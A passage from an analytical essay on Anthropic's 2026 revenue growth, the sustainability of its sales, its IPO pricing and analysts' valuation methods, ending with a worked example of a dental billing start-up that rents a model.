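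| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $17.9 billion | $13.9 billion |
| October–December 2027 | | $464 billion | $75 billion |
| October–December 2028 | | $6.3 trillion | $171 billion |

A constant growth rate gives sales of $12.1 trillion for the whole of 2028, and a slowing rate gives $528 billion, a 23-fold difference. The constant rate fits past sales better, with an average error of 10 percent compared with 23 percent. But it implies that one company's sales will equal about a tenth of world GDP within three years, so a good fit to six quarters is no reason to believe a forecast for 2028.

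The second curve also depends heavily on the assumed slowdown. If growth shrinks by 5 percent each quarter instead of 10 percent, the curve projects revenue of $1.9 trillion in 2028 and fits the recorded revenue better.

Cape Fear Advisors also considers a much sharper slowdown. Anthropic's growth in the third quarter was about a third of its growth in the second. If growth kept falling by two thirds each quarter, it would be 15 percent, then 5, then less than 2, and the next four quarters would bring in about $82 billion. Sales would level off at around $21 billion a quarter, or $84 billion in 2028. Cape Fear Advisors also measured eight growth rates from the prospectus, and the slowest gives $193 billion for the coming year. The firm thinks two more quarters would show which estimate is closer, but not how fast revenue will grow after that.

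Customers paid about $27 billion in three months for the models of mid-2026. You and Bye argue that revenue would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving, because many firms have not yet adopted them.

How far AI revenue could grow depends on whether each improvement opens a new market. OpenAI had revenue of $28 million in 2022, mostly before it launched ChatGPT. Its run rate passed $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye see a similar burst of growth from coding agents, which became much more useful in late 2025. Each burst may follow its own S-shaped adoption curve, so total revenue keeps rising only as long as a new curve begins before the last one flattens. The next burst might come from agents that handle large projects, or from office work other than programming. Nobody can tell from six quarters of sales how many bursts remain,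 just as nobody can tell from three years of dental software sales how many dentists will eventually buy.

### How dependable the revenue is

Sceptics also question whether the revenue will last. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing two or three of them would hurt, but no customer accounted for more than 10 percent, and the top five's share had fallen to 21 percent by the third quarter.

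The rest of the customer base is broad. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they paid $26.1 billion, about $2.2 million each. Another 40 million or so smaller customers paid an average of about $230. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, counts 1,900 businesses that spend more than $1 million a year, up from fewer than a hundred a year earlier. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. Customers who were only trying out a new product would be unlikely to increase their spending that much.

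But these sales can also stop quickly, because usage charges brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue and a customer can cut its usage without cancelling anything. Anthropic had $13.8 billion of signed contracts for future revenue at the end of September, less than it sells in a quarter. It had also promised to pay suppliers $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, mainly for computing. Four quarters like the third would bring in $67.8 billion, so sales have to grow to cover those payments, even before salaries. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which gives it time. Damodaran points out that nobody has yet seen whether businesses keep paying for AI agents in a recession.

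Customers who broke Anthropic's rules or commercial terms accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue, or roughly $2 billion in nine months. The company would lose much of that revenue by enforcing its rules. It also has to keep replacing its products, since more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months.

Another worry is that AI companies pay one another. Semafor's *2025 tech predictions that came true and what we didn’t see coming* calls such circular funding the biggest story of late 2025. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on hosting by Google. If Google invests a dollar and Anthropic spends it on Google's computers, Google records a dollar of sales even though no outside customer has paid.

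That inflates the revenue of cloud companies and chipmakers, but not Anthropic's. Anthropic is instead exposed through customers that are themselves AI start-ups and pay for Claude with their investors' money. NeoCognition's $600,000 a month may be an example. If venture capital became scarce, such customers would buy less, however useful they found the models.

### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

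Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47 percent, assuming customers had used the models just as much.

A shortage of computers probably mattered more. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, including $5 billion on short-term capacity that cost far more than its long-term contracts. This helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A company with idle servers would be unlikely to pay such prices. Lee's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* makes a similar case for the large cloud companies, whose heads say they are building data centres to fill orders they already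 have. This is good evidence of strong current demand, though some of those orders come from AI companies that are themselves counting on future growth.

Mowshowitz mostly blames the products for the slowdown. He writes that users disliked several of Anthropic's models that year while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. But if a few disappointing releases can send customers to a rival, Anthropic's revenue is less secure than its retention figure suggests.

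OpenAI's results support part of his explanation. Its sales grew by nearly half in the same three months, helped by new models, agents and what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls "aggressive price cuts", so demand for AI in general had not run out. But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. It spent $2.09 for every dollar it took in, and its investors are paying for more than half of its spending. Much of the loss may have gone on developing new models, so it does not prove that OpenAI sells its services below cost.

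Cheaper open models are the more lasting threat. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a complaint that some of them are as good "without the price tag". Damodaran attributes the slowdown partly to businesses moving to open models, along with limited computing capacity and OpenAI's gains. Companies that build products on Claude could save the most by switching. Cursor, a coding tool, based one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. American firms also host Moonshot's newer model, K3, for customers who do not want to send their data to China.

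Such customers may also leave because Anthropic competes with them. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. An AI developer that tries to collect more of the $40 trillion that knowledge workers earn will keep risking the loss of customers this way, since many of them are trying to collect the same money.

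There is little evidence so far for Mowshowitz's prediction of a quick recovery. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of 23 percent in about three months. That is very fast growth for a company of that size, but it is half the pace of the summer.

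## From a market size to one company's revenue and value

Anthropic's run rate at the end of October 2026, about $80 billion, was 0.2 percent of the $40 trillion that the world's knowledge workers earn. To judge how far that fraction could rise, an analyst can split it into parts that someone could check:

revenue = W × c × h × k × s

As in the earlier formula for all AI sellers, W is the wage bill and k is the price of AI as a fraction of the wage. The share of the work that AI takes over is now split into c, the share that AI can do, and h, the fraction of that work that employers hand over. The company gets a share s of what customers pay. The formula leaves out any growth in the amount of work, which could raise the result. The percentages below are invented.

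| Step | Percentage | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | | $40 trillion |
| Work that AI can do | 25% | $10 trillion |
| Work that employers hand over | 40% | $4 trillion |
| AI's price compared with the wage | 20% | $800 billion |
| The company's share | 25% | $200 billion |

The result, $200 billion, is 0.5 percent of the wage bill. It is also about what Anthropic reportedly aims to earn by 2030, but many other sets of percentages would give the same figure.

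Halving all four percentages gives $12.5 billion, which is less than Anthropic took in between July and September 2026. Doubling them gives $3.2 trillion, or about 3 percent of world GDP. The second result is 256 times the first, though no percentage in either case looks absurd.

Errors in the four percentages might partly cancel out. Suppose the true value of each is equally likely to be half or twice the value in the table, independently of the others. Fourteen of the sixteen equally likely combinations then give between $50 billion and $800 billion. The average of all sixteen is $488 billion, more than twice the middle result, and two fifths of that average comes from the one combination in which all four percentages double. An investor can therefore reasonably pay for an outcome that will probably not happen, as long as its chance is not much smaller than the investor thinks.

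### Evidence for each fraction

To estimate how much of a job AI can do, a researcher could draw a random sample of tasks from the job's records, give them to a model and have the employer grade the results without knowing who did the work. The sample has to be random because published tests favour tasks that are easy to grade.

Spending records show how much work employers hand over to AI. In the table, customers pay AI sellers $800 billion, or 2 percent of wages, which is $67 a month for someone who earns $40,000 a year. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) cites comparable figures from Anthropic's prospectus. Businesses pay under $75 a month for each Claude user who doesn't program with Claude Code, and about $1,500 a month for each of the heaviest 5 percent of users, who do. To reach the $200 billion result, employers would therefore have to spend nearly $75 a month on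 AI for the average knowledge worker worldwide, or a smaller number of workers would have to use AI as heavily as programmers do.

The price of a task changes over time. Armstrong reports that, according to Anthropic, each new model cuts the cost of a task by 25 to 45 percent. If customers pay that much less per task, they have to buy 33 to 82 percent more tasks to keep revenue level. Four cuts of 35 percent would reduce the price from 20 percent of the wage to less than 4 percent. So far, demand has kept up with the price cuts. Anthropic cut prices when it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and its quarterly growth rose from 48 to 132 percent. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, so the faster growth was not due to the price cut alone.

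A company's share of the market can change quickly when rival products are similar. *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) cites the Arena leaderboard, on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and OpenAI was fourth among the leading developers with 1,481. On that kind of scale, a 22-point gap means voters prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 times in 100. Businesses may see a larger difference in programming, where they have more at stake than in a chat.

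### Why the fractions move together

A better model can do more work, and employers will also trust it with more of the work it can do. A lower price encourages them further. These links make very high and very low totals more likely than if the fractions were unrelated.

陆 argues that the larger Anthropic's potential market is, the smaller the cut a model developer may be able to take, because AI that every business uses may become like electricity, which people buy in huge quantities at a low price. Suppose AI can do 50 percent of knowledge work and employers give it 60 percent of that work, but competition lowers the price to 5 percent of the wage and the company's share to 15 percent. AI then does three times as much work as in the first table, but the company earns $90 billion, less than half of what it earns there.

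Morningstar's analyst disagrees about the price. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, Khan (2026) argues that each new ability lets AI do new kinds of work and that businesses will pay extra for the best model, as they have for the best software for more than two decades. If so, the share of work that AI can do could grow without the price collapsing. This is probably the most important disagreement between Anthropic's admirers and its critics. The evidence so far is mixed, because customers pay a premium for the newest models but the premium on any one model doesn't last long.

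### Working backwards from a price

An investor can also start from the share price and ask what it requires. Suppose investors pay P for a company and want a return of r a year. If the company pays out nothing in the meantime, it has to be worth P(1 + r)^n after n years. If the stock market then values companies at M times their yearly profit, and the company keeps a fraction m of its revenue as profit after tax, it needs revenue of

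R = P(1 + r)^n / (M × m)

Many people made this calculation for Anthropic at $2 trillion because some of its backers told the Financial Times in August that they expected at least that much (Gerut, 2026). Damodaran's *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* works through the calculation. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) uses less demanding assumptions, as does Chan Ahn, whom the brokerage Webull quotes. Phalippou used a price of $1.4 trillion, the top of the range that Anthropic announced on November 10.

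| Source | Price | Return and wait | Profit kept after tax | Multiple of profit | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalippou | $1.4 trillion | none | 20% | 25 | $280 billion |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $2 trillion | 10% a year to 2031 | 23.7% | 21.3 | $519 billion |
| Ahn | $2 trillion | 10% a year to 2036 | 25% | 25 | $725 billion |
| Damodaran | $2 trillion | 10% a year for 10 years | 30% | about 14 | $1.2 trillion |
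| Damodaran | $2 trillion | 10% a year for 15 years | 30% | about 14 | nearly $2 trillion |

(Damodaran doesn't state a multiple, but his figures imply one of about 14.)

Much of the range comes from how long investors are assumed to wait for their return. Phalippou asks what profit would support the price if it never had to rise. An investor who wants 10 percent a year for ten years needs the company to become 2.6 times as valuable, which would turn the $280 billion into $726 billion. Two results are also lower than the formula gives. Ahn's assumptions give about $830 billion, unless the company produces a good deal of cash along the way. Bernstein and Cummings's assumptions give $638 billion, and their result of $519 billion fits a starting price of about $1.6 trillion.

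Dividing the required revenue by the size of the market gives the share the company would need. If customers spend $4 trillion a year on AI products when the market matures, $1.2 trillion is a 30 percent share. If they spend $2 trillion, it is 60 percent, which would leave 40 percent for OpenAI, Google and everyone else.

The same method can solve for other unknowns. Morningstar (2026) took SpaceX's offer price of $135 a share and two scenarios for its future, and calculated that the better scenario, "Moonshot", would need a 77 percent probability to justify that price. Morningstar considered this far too optimistic. Cape Fear Advisors solved for the return on Anthropic's shares, assuming that they cost $2 trillion in total and that after the coming year revenue grows as fast as that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, did in its best decade from a similar size. Buyers would earn 2.2 to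 4.5 percent a year for ten years if revenue in the coming year is $82 billion, and 11.4 to 13.9 percent if it is $193 billion. US government bonds paid about 5 percent, so at the lower revenue figure buyers would take on a great deal of risk and earn less than they would from the bonds.

### Damodaran's valuations in 2026

Damodaran also values companies by working forwards from market size to revenue to profit. In the slides *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!* (2026), he revised his SpaceX valuation after reading the company's prospectus. He rejected its market figures and put the market for AI products and services at $3 trillion to $4 trillion. SpaceX had just acquired the coding tool Cursor and clearly wanted business customers, so he doubled his target for its AI revenue from $80 billion to $160 billion.

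He also cut his estimate of the AI business's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before tax, from 45 to 25 percent. He thought competition and the cost of running the models would hold it down. His estimate of operating profit from AI therefore rose only from $36 billion to $40 billion, and SpaceX would have to invest much more to earn it. His estimate for the whole company, including rockets and satellites, hardly changed.

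His October valuation of Anthropic was far more generous. According to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thought revenue could plausibly approach $1 trillion in 2036, with a worst case of $200 billion and a best case of $1.5 trillion. He assumed an operating margin of 27.5 percent, a cost of capital of 9.74 percent and $3 of extra yearly sales for each dollar invested.

| | SpaceX's AI business, June | All AI product companies, August | Anthropic, October |
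|---|---|---|---|
| Market | $3–4 trillion | $5 trillion needed in ten years | not stated |
| Revenue | $160 billion | $5 trillion | about $1 trillion |
| Share of the market | 4–5% | 100% | 25–33% of June's estimate |
| Operating margin | 25% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Value | $1.25–1.35 trillion for all of SpaceX | $5 trillion, taken from market prices | $1.48 trillion |

In June Damodaran expected a market of at most $4 trillion, but in August he calculated that the prices of AI companies required $5 trillion. If his June estimate is right, and Anthropic is worth $1.48 trillion, investors must be paying too much for some of its rivals. Alternatively, he might have raised his estimate of the market by October.

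The range matters more than the central figure. If Anthropic's value rose and fell in proportion to its revenue, it would be worth about $300 billion in his worst case and $2.2 trillion in his best. Both $1 trillion and $2 trillion are inside that range, so his work doesn't rule out either as a fair price.

### Bills that come due whatever happens

Anthropic has promised to pay for computers years before it knows how many it will need. Bernstein and Cummings count $795 billion of commitments over ten years, including $516 billion that the company cannot easily cancel. By November 10, according to Phalippou, the total had reached $900.9 billion, with about $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Damodaran notes that computing costs had fallen from more than 250 percent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue to 48 percent. If they stayed at 48 percent, Anthropic would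 need average revenue of about $220 billion a year through 2030 to cover these commitments, roughly three times the pace of its sales in late 2026.

Bernstein and Cummings calculate that Anthropic would lose half its value, or $1 trillion, if its revenue in 2031 were $251 billion, about half of the $519 billion needed to justify its price. The loss would probably be larger, because profit would fall by a larger percentage than revenue if some costs were fixed. At $519 billion of revenue and an operating margin of 30 percent, Anthropic would earn $156 billion. Suppose $50 billion of its yearly costs are payments it can't cancel and its other costs fall in line with revenue. At $251 billion of revenue, it would then earn about $50 billion, two thirds less.

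The commitments can also help a company. If AI demand keeps exceeding the supply of computers, a company that has reserved capacity can serve customers whom rivals have to turn away. Khan counts Anthropic's long-term computing deals among the reasons to expect good returns. But the contracts are dangerous if demand is weak, so they make both the hopeful and the gloomy forecasts more extreme.

PitchBook (2026) tested how much the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, matters at the $965 billion valuation private investors paid in May. Supporting that valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. With a gross margin below 35 percent, the company's estimated value fell by 70 to 81 percent.

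### Whether anyone can value such a company

Phalippou thinks it is misguided to value Anthropic by forecasting its revenue. A private equity buyer who sets a business plan and a selling date can use a valuation model to set a maximum price, and can later check the plan against the results. An analyst forecasting the cash flows of a mature electricity utility also has some evidence to work from. But Anthropic's main product barely existed a few years ago and the leading model can change within months, so Phalippou sees no evidence for attaching probabilities to its revenue in 2036. Raising the assumed growth rate after the forecast period from 3 to 3.5 percent can add hundreds of billions of dollars to the estimated value.

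This is a strong objection to treating $1.48 trillion as a measurement. Damodaran would accept part of it, since he wrote that other people could reasonably value SpaceX at $3 trillion or at half a trillion. But an investor who refuses to make a forecast still has to decide whether to buy at the price on offer. Phalippou's own calculation of $280 billion in revenue helps with that decision because it gives doubters and believers the same number to argue about.

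Phalippou also values Anthropic at under $1 billion, but gives no valuation model. The figure is hard to take literally, since the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Armstrong. Phalippou's more serious argument is that the high cost of building models keeps newcomers out but doesn't protect Anthropic from Google, OpenAI and others that have already spent the money. Chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers may also take much of the profit.

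### The case for paying the price

Khan gives Anthropic a "narrow moat", Morningstar's term for a competitive advantage likely to last at least ten years. Khan attributes the advantage mainly to research skill and lower costs, and expects Anthropic to keep turning that skill into better models. Most businesses have only begun to use AI, so Anthropic's sales could keep growing even if its market share does not. Khan also expects more products like Claude Code that customers use directly and find hard to replace.

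The investment firm Coatue, which had helped lead a February 2026 funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, gave figures for a similar view. According to Newcomer (2026), it told prospective investors that in 2031 Anthropic would have $200 billion of revenue and $48 billion of EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and the falling value of equipment). Coatue thought Anthropic could then be worth $2.4 trillion.

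That forecast implied an excellent return for someone who bought at $380 billion. Someone who paid $1.5 trillion in November would earn about 10 percent a year if it came true, which is no more than most of these analysts would require for the risk. Coatue also assumed that investors in 2030 would pay 41 times the next year's EBITDA. At 21 times, roughly the multiple of profit that Bernstein and Cummings took from today's large technology companies, Anthropic would be worth about $1 trillion.

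The best reply is that Coatue's revenue forecast may be much too low. Euronext (2026) describes a valuation that depends on revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, three years earlier than Coatue forecasts. At a required return of 10 percent, revenue that arrives three years sooner is worth a third more today. Anthropic has beaten its own forecasts before, so 2028 is plausible, but its sales would have to grow by roughly 90 percent a year from about $55 billion in 2026.

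### What buyers paid

SpaceX offered its shares in June 2026 at $135 each, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. It raised $75 billion, and the shares opened at $150, according to CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Morningstar valued each share at $63. Its *When Unicorns Fly* values the whole company at $780 billion, less than half the valuation at the offer price.

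Anthropic planned to sell shares in its IPO at $70 to $78 each, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), but set the final price at $83 on November 18. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

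| Anthropic's shares | Price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, November 18 | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, November 19 | just over $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| Around November 22 | $88.91 | $1.6 trillion |

The opening price comes from *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026), the closing price from *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and the last price from *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis* (InTickers).

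The offer price was within 2 percent of Damodaran's October valuation. This closeness is weak support for either number, because private investors were already trading Anthropic's shares at a value of $1.4 trillion when he published, and both he and the company's bankers knew that.

First-day gains don't prove the sceptics wrong either. Damodaran and Morningstar both thought SpaceX was overpriced, but wrote beforehand that its shares might well rise at first. Anthropic's value then fell by about $400 billion within days of its first trade, though nobody had learned anything important about the AI market of 2036. The company had sold only about 5 percent of its shares, so a fairly small group of eager or nervous investors could move its whole valuation.

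The mood of the wider stock market also mattered. US share indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic began trading. Two weeks earlier, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen by nearly 6 percent in a day. Damodaran (2026) argues in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* that investors had begun to distinguish between companies that build data centres, those that supply the builders, and those that rent the computers to sell AI products. These companies' interests can conflict. Cheaper chips, for example, would hurt Nvidia and help Anthropic.

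### A start-up that rents its model

The formula also works for the invented dental billing company. Billing clerks earn $6 billion a year. Tools like the company's can do half of their work, and a fifth of practices use them for that half, so the tools replace $600 million in wages. They cost 30 percent of the wages they replace, so practices pay all sellers a total of $180 million a year. The company's 5 percent share is $9 million. It would reach the founders' three-year target of $36 million if two fifths of practices used such a tool and its share doubled to 10 percent.

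The company pays a developer such as Anthropic each time the tool reads a claim or writes an appeal, instead of training its own model. The table lists invented costs for the year in which the company reaches its target.

| Where the money goes | Per practice | 6,000 practices |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $1,800 | $10.8 million |
| Hosting and payment fees | $300 | $1.8 million |
| Customer support | $900 | $5.4 million |
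| Sales and marketing | $1,200 | $7.2 million |
| Engineers and office | $1,200 | $7.2 million |
| Operating profit | $600 | $3.6 million |
| Total | $6,000 | $36 million |

The tool replaces $20,000 of a clerk's work in each practice. The dentist pays 30 percent of that for the tool, but the model developer receives only 9 percent. A developer that sells through other companies must therefore use the lower percentage to convert wages into its own revenue. The start-up's profit is 2.4 percent of the $25,000 benefit to each practice, close to the 2.2 percent that Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general.

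After tax at 21 percent, the company would keep about $2.8 million. At 25 times that profit, it would be worth $71 million in three years. An investor who wants a 30 percent annual return for the risk would pay about $32 million for the whole company today, and less after allowing for the chance that it misses its target.

With a margin of $600, small changes can decide whether the company survives. If difficult claims need a third more computing than planned, the model bill rises by $600, which eliminates the profit. If a rival sells an equally good tool for $3,000 and the company has to match that price, the revenue covers only the model, hosting and support, leaving nothing for salespeople or engineers.

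A cheaper model raises the company's profit, though perhaps not for long. If the developer cut its price by 40 percent, the company would save $720 and more than double its profit. But competing start-ups rent the same models, so they would get the same saving, and one of them would soon pass it on to dentists. The company gains more from doing something its rivals can't copy quickly. For instance, it might find that a cheap open model can handle routine claims, which would cut its model bill to $600 and triple its profit until rivals found out.

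The developer could also enter the market itself. Khan lists healthcare among the fields in which Anthropic is likely to launch its own products. If the developer charges $1,800 for the model but spends only $900 running it, it could sell the tool for $900 less than the start-up does and still make $600 on each practice. The start-up's best protection is work that a large developer may not bother with, such as connecting to old record-keeping programs and learning why each insurer rejects claims.

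### The questions that change an estimate most

The table below starts from the $200 billion in the first illustration and assumes it arrives in five years. It uses the tax rate, operating margin, multiple and required return that Bernstein and Cummings chose, then changes one input at a time.

| Change | Value today |
|---|---|
| None | $630 billion |
| The wage bill is $30 trillion instead of $40 trillion | $470 billion |
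| The revenue arrives three years late | $470 billion |
| The company's share is half as large, and so are its costs | $310 billion |
| The operating margin is 15% instead of 30% | $310 billion |
| AI's price is half as high, with the same work and costs | a loss of $40 billion a year |

Halving the price reduces revenue as much as halving the company's market share, but it leaves less profit because the company still needs as many computers as before. For an investor in Anthropic, the most important questions are therefore how much customers will pay for a task once several developers' models can do it equally well, and whether the cost of running the model will fall as fast as that price. The next most important is whether, and how soon, employers will hand over other office work as readily as programming.

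The dental company's founders need to know whether practices will renew at $6,000 when a cheaper tool appears, how much computing a difficult claim uses, and whether their supplier plans to sell billing software. It hardly matters to them whether clerks earn $5 billion or $6 billion in total.
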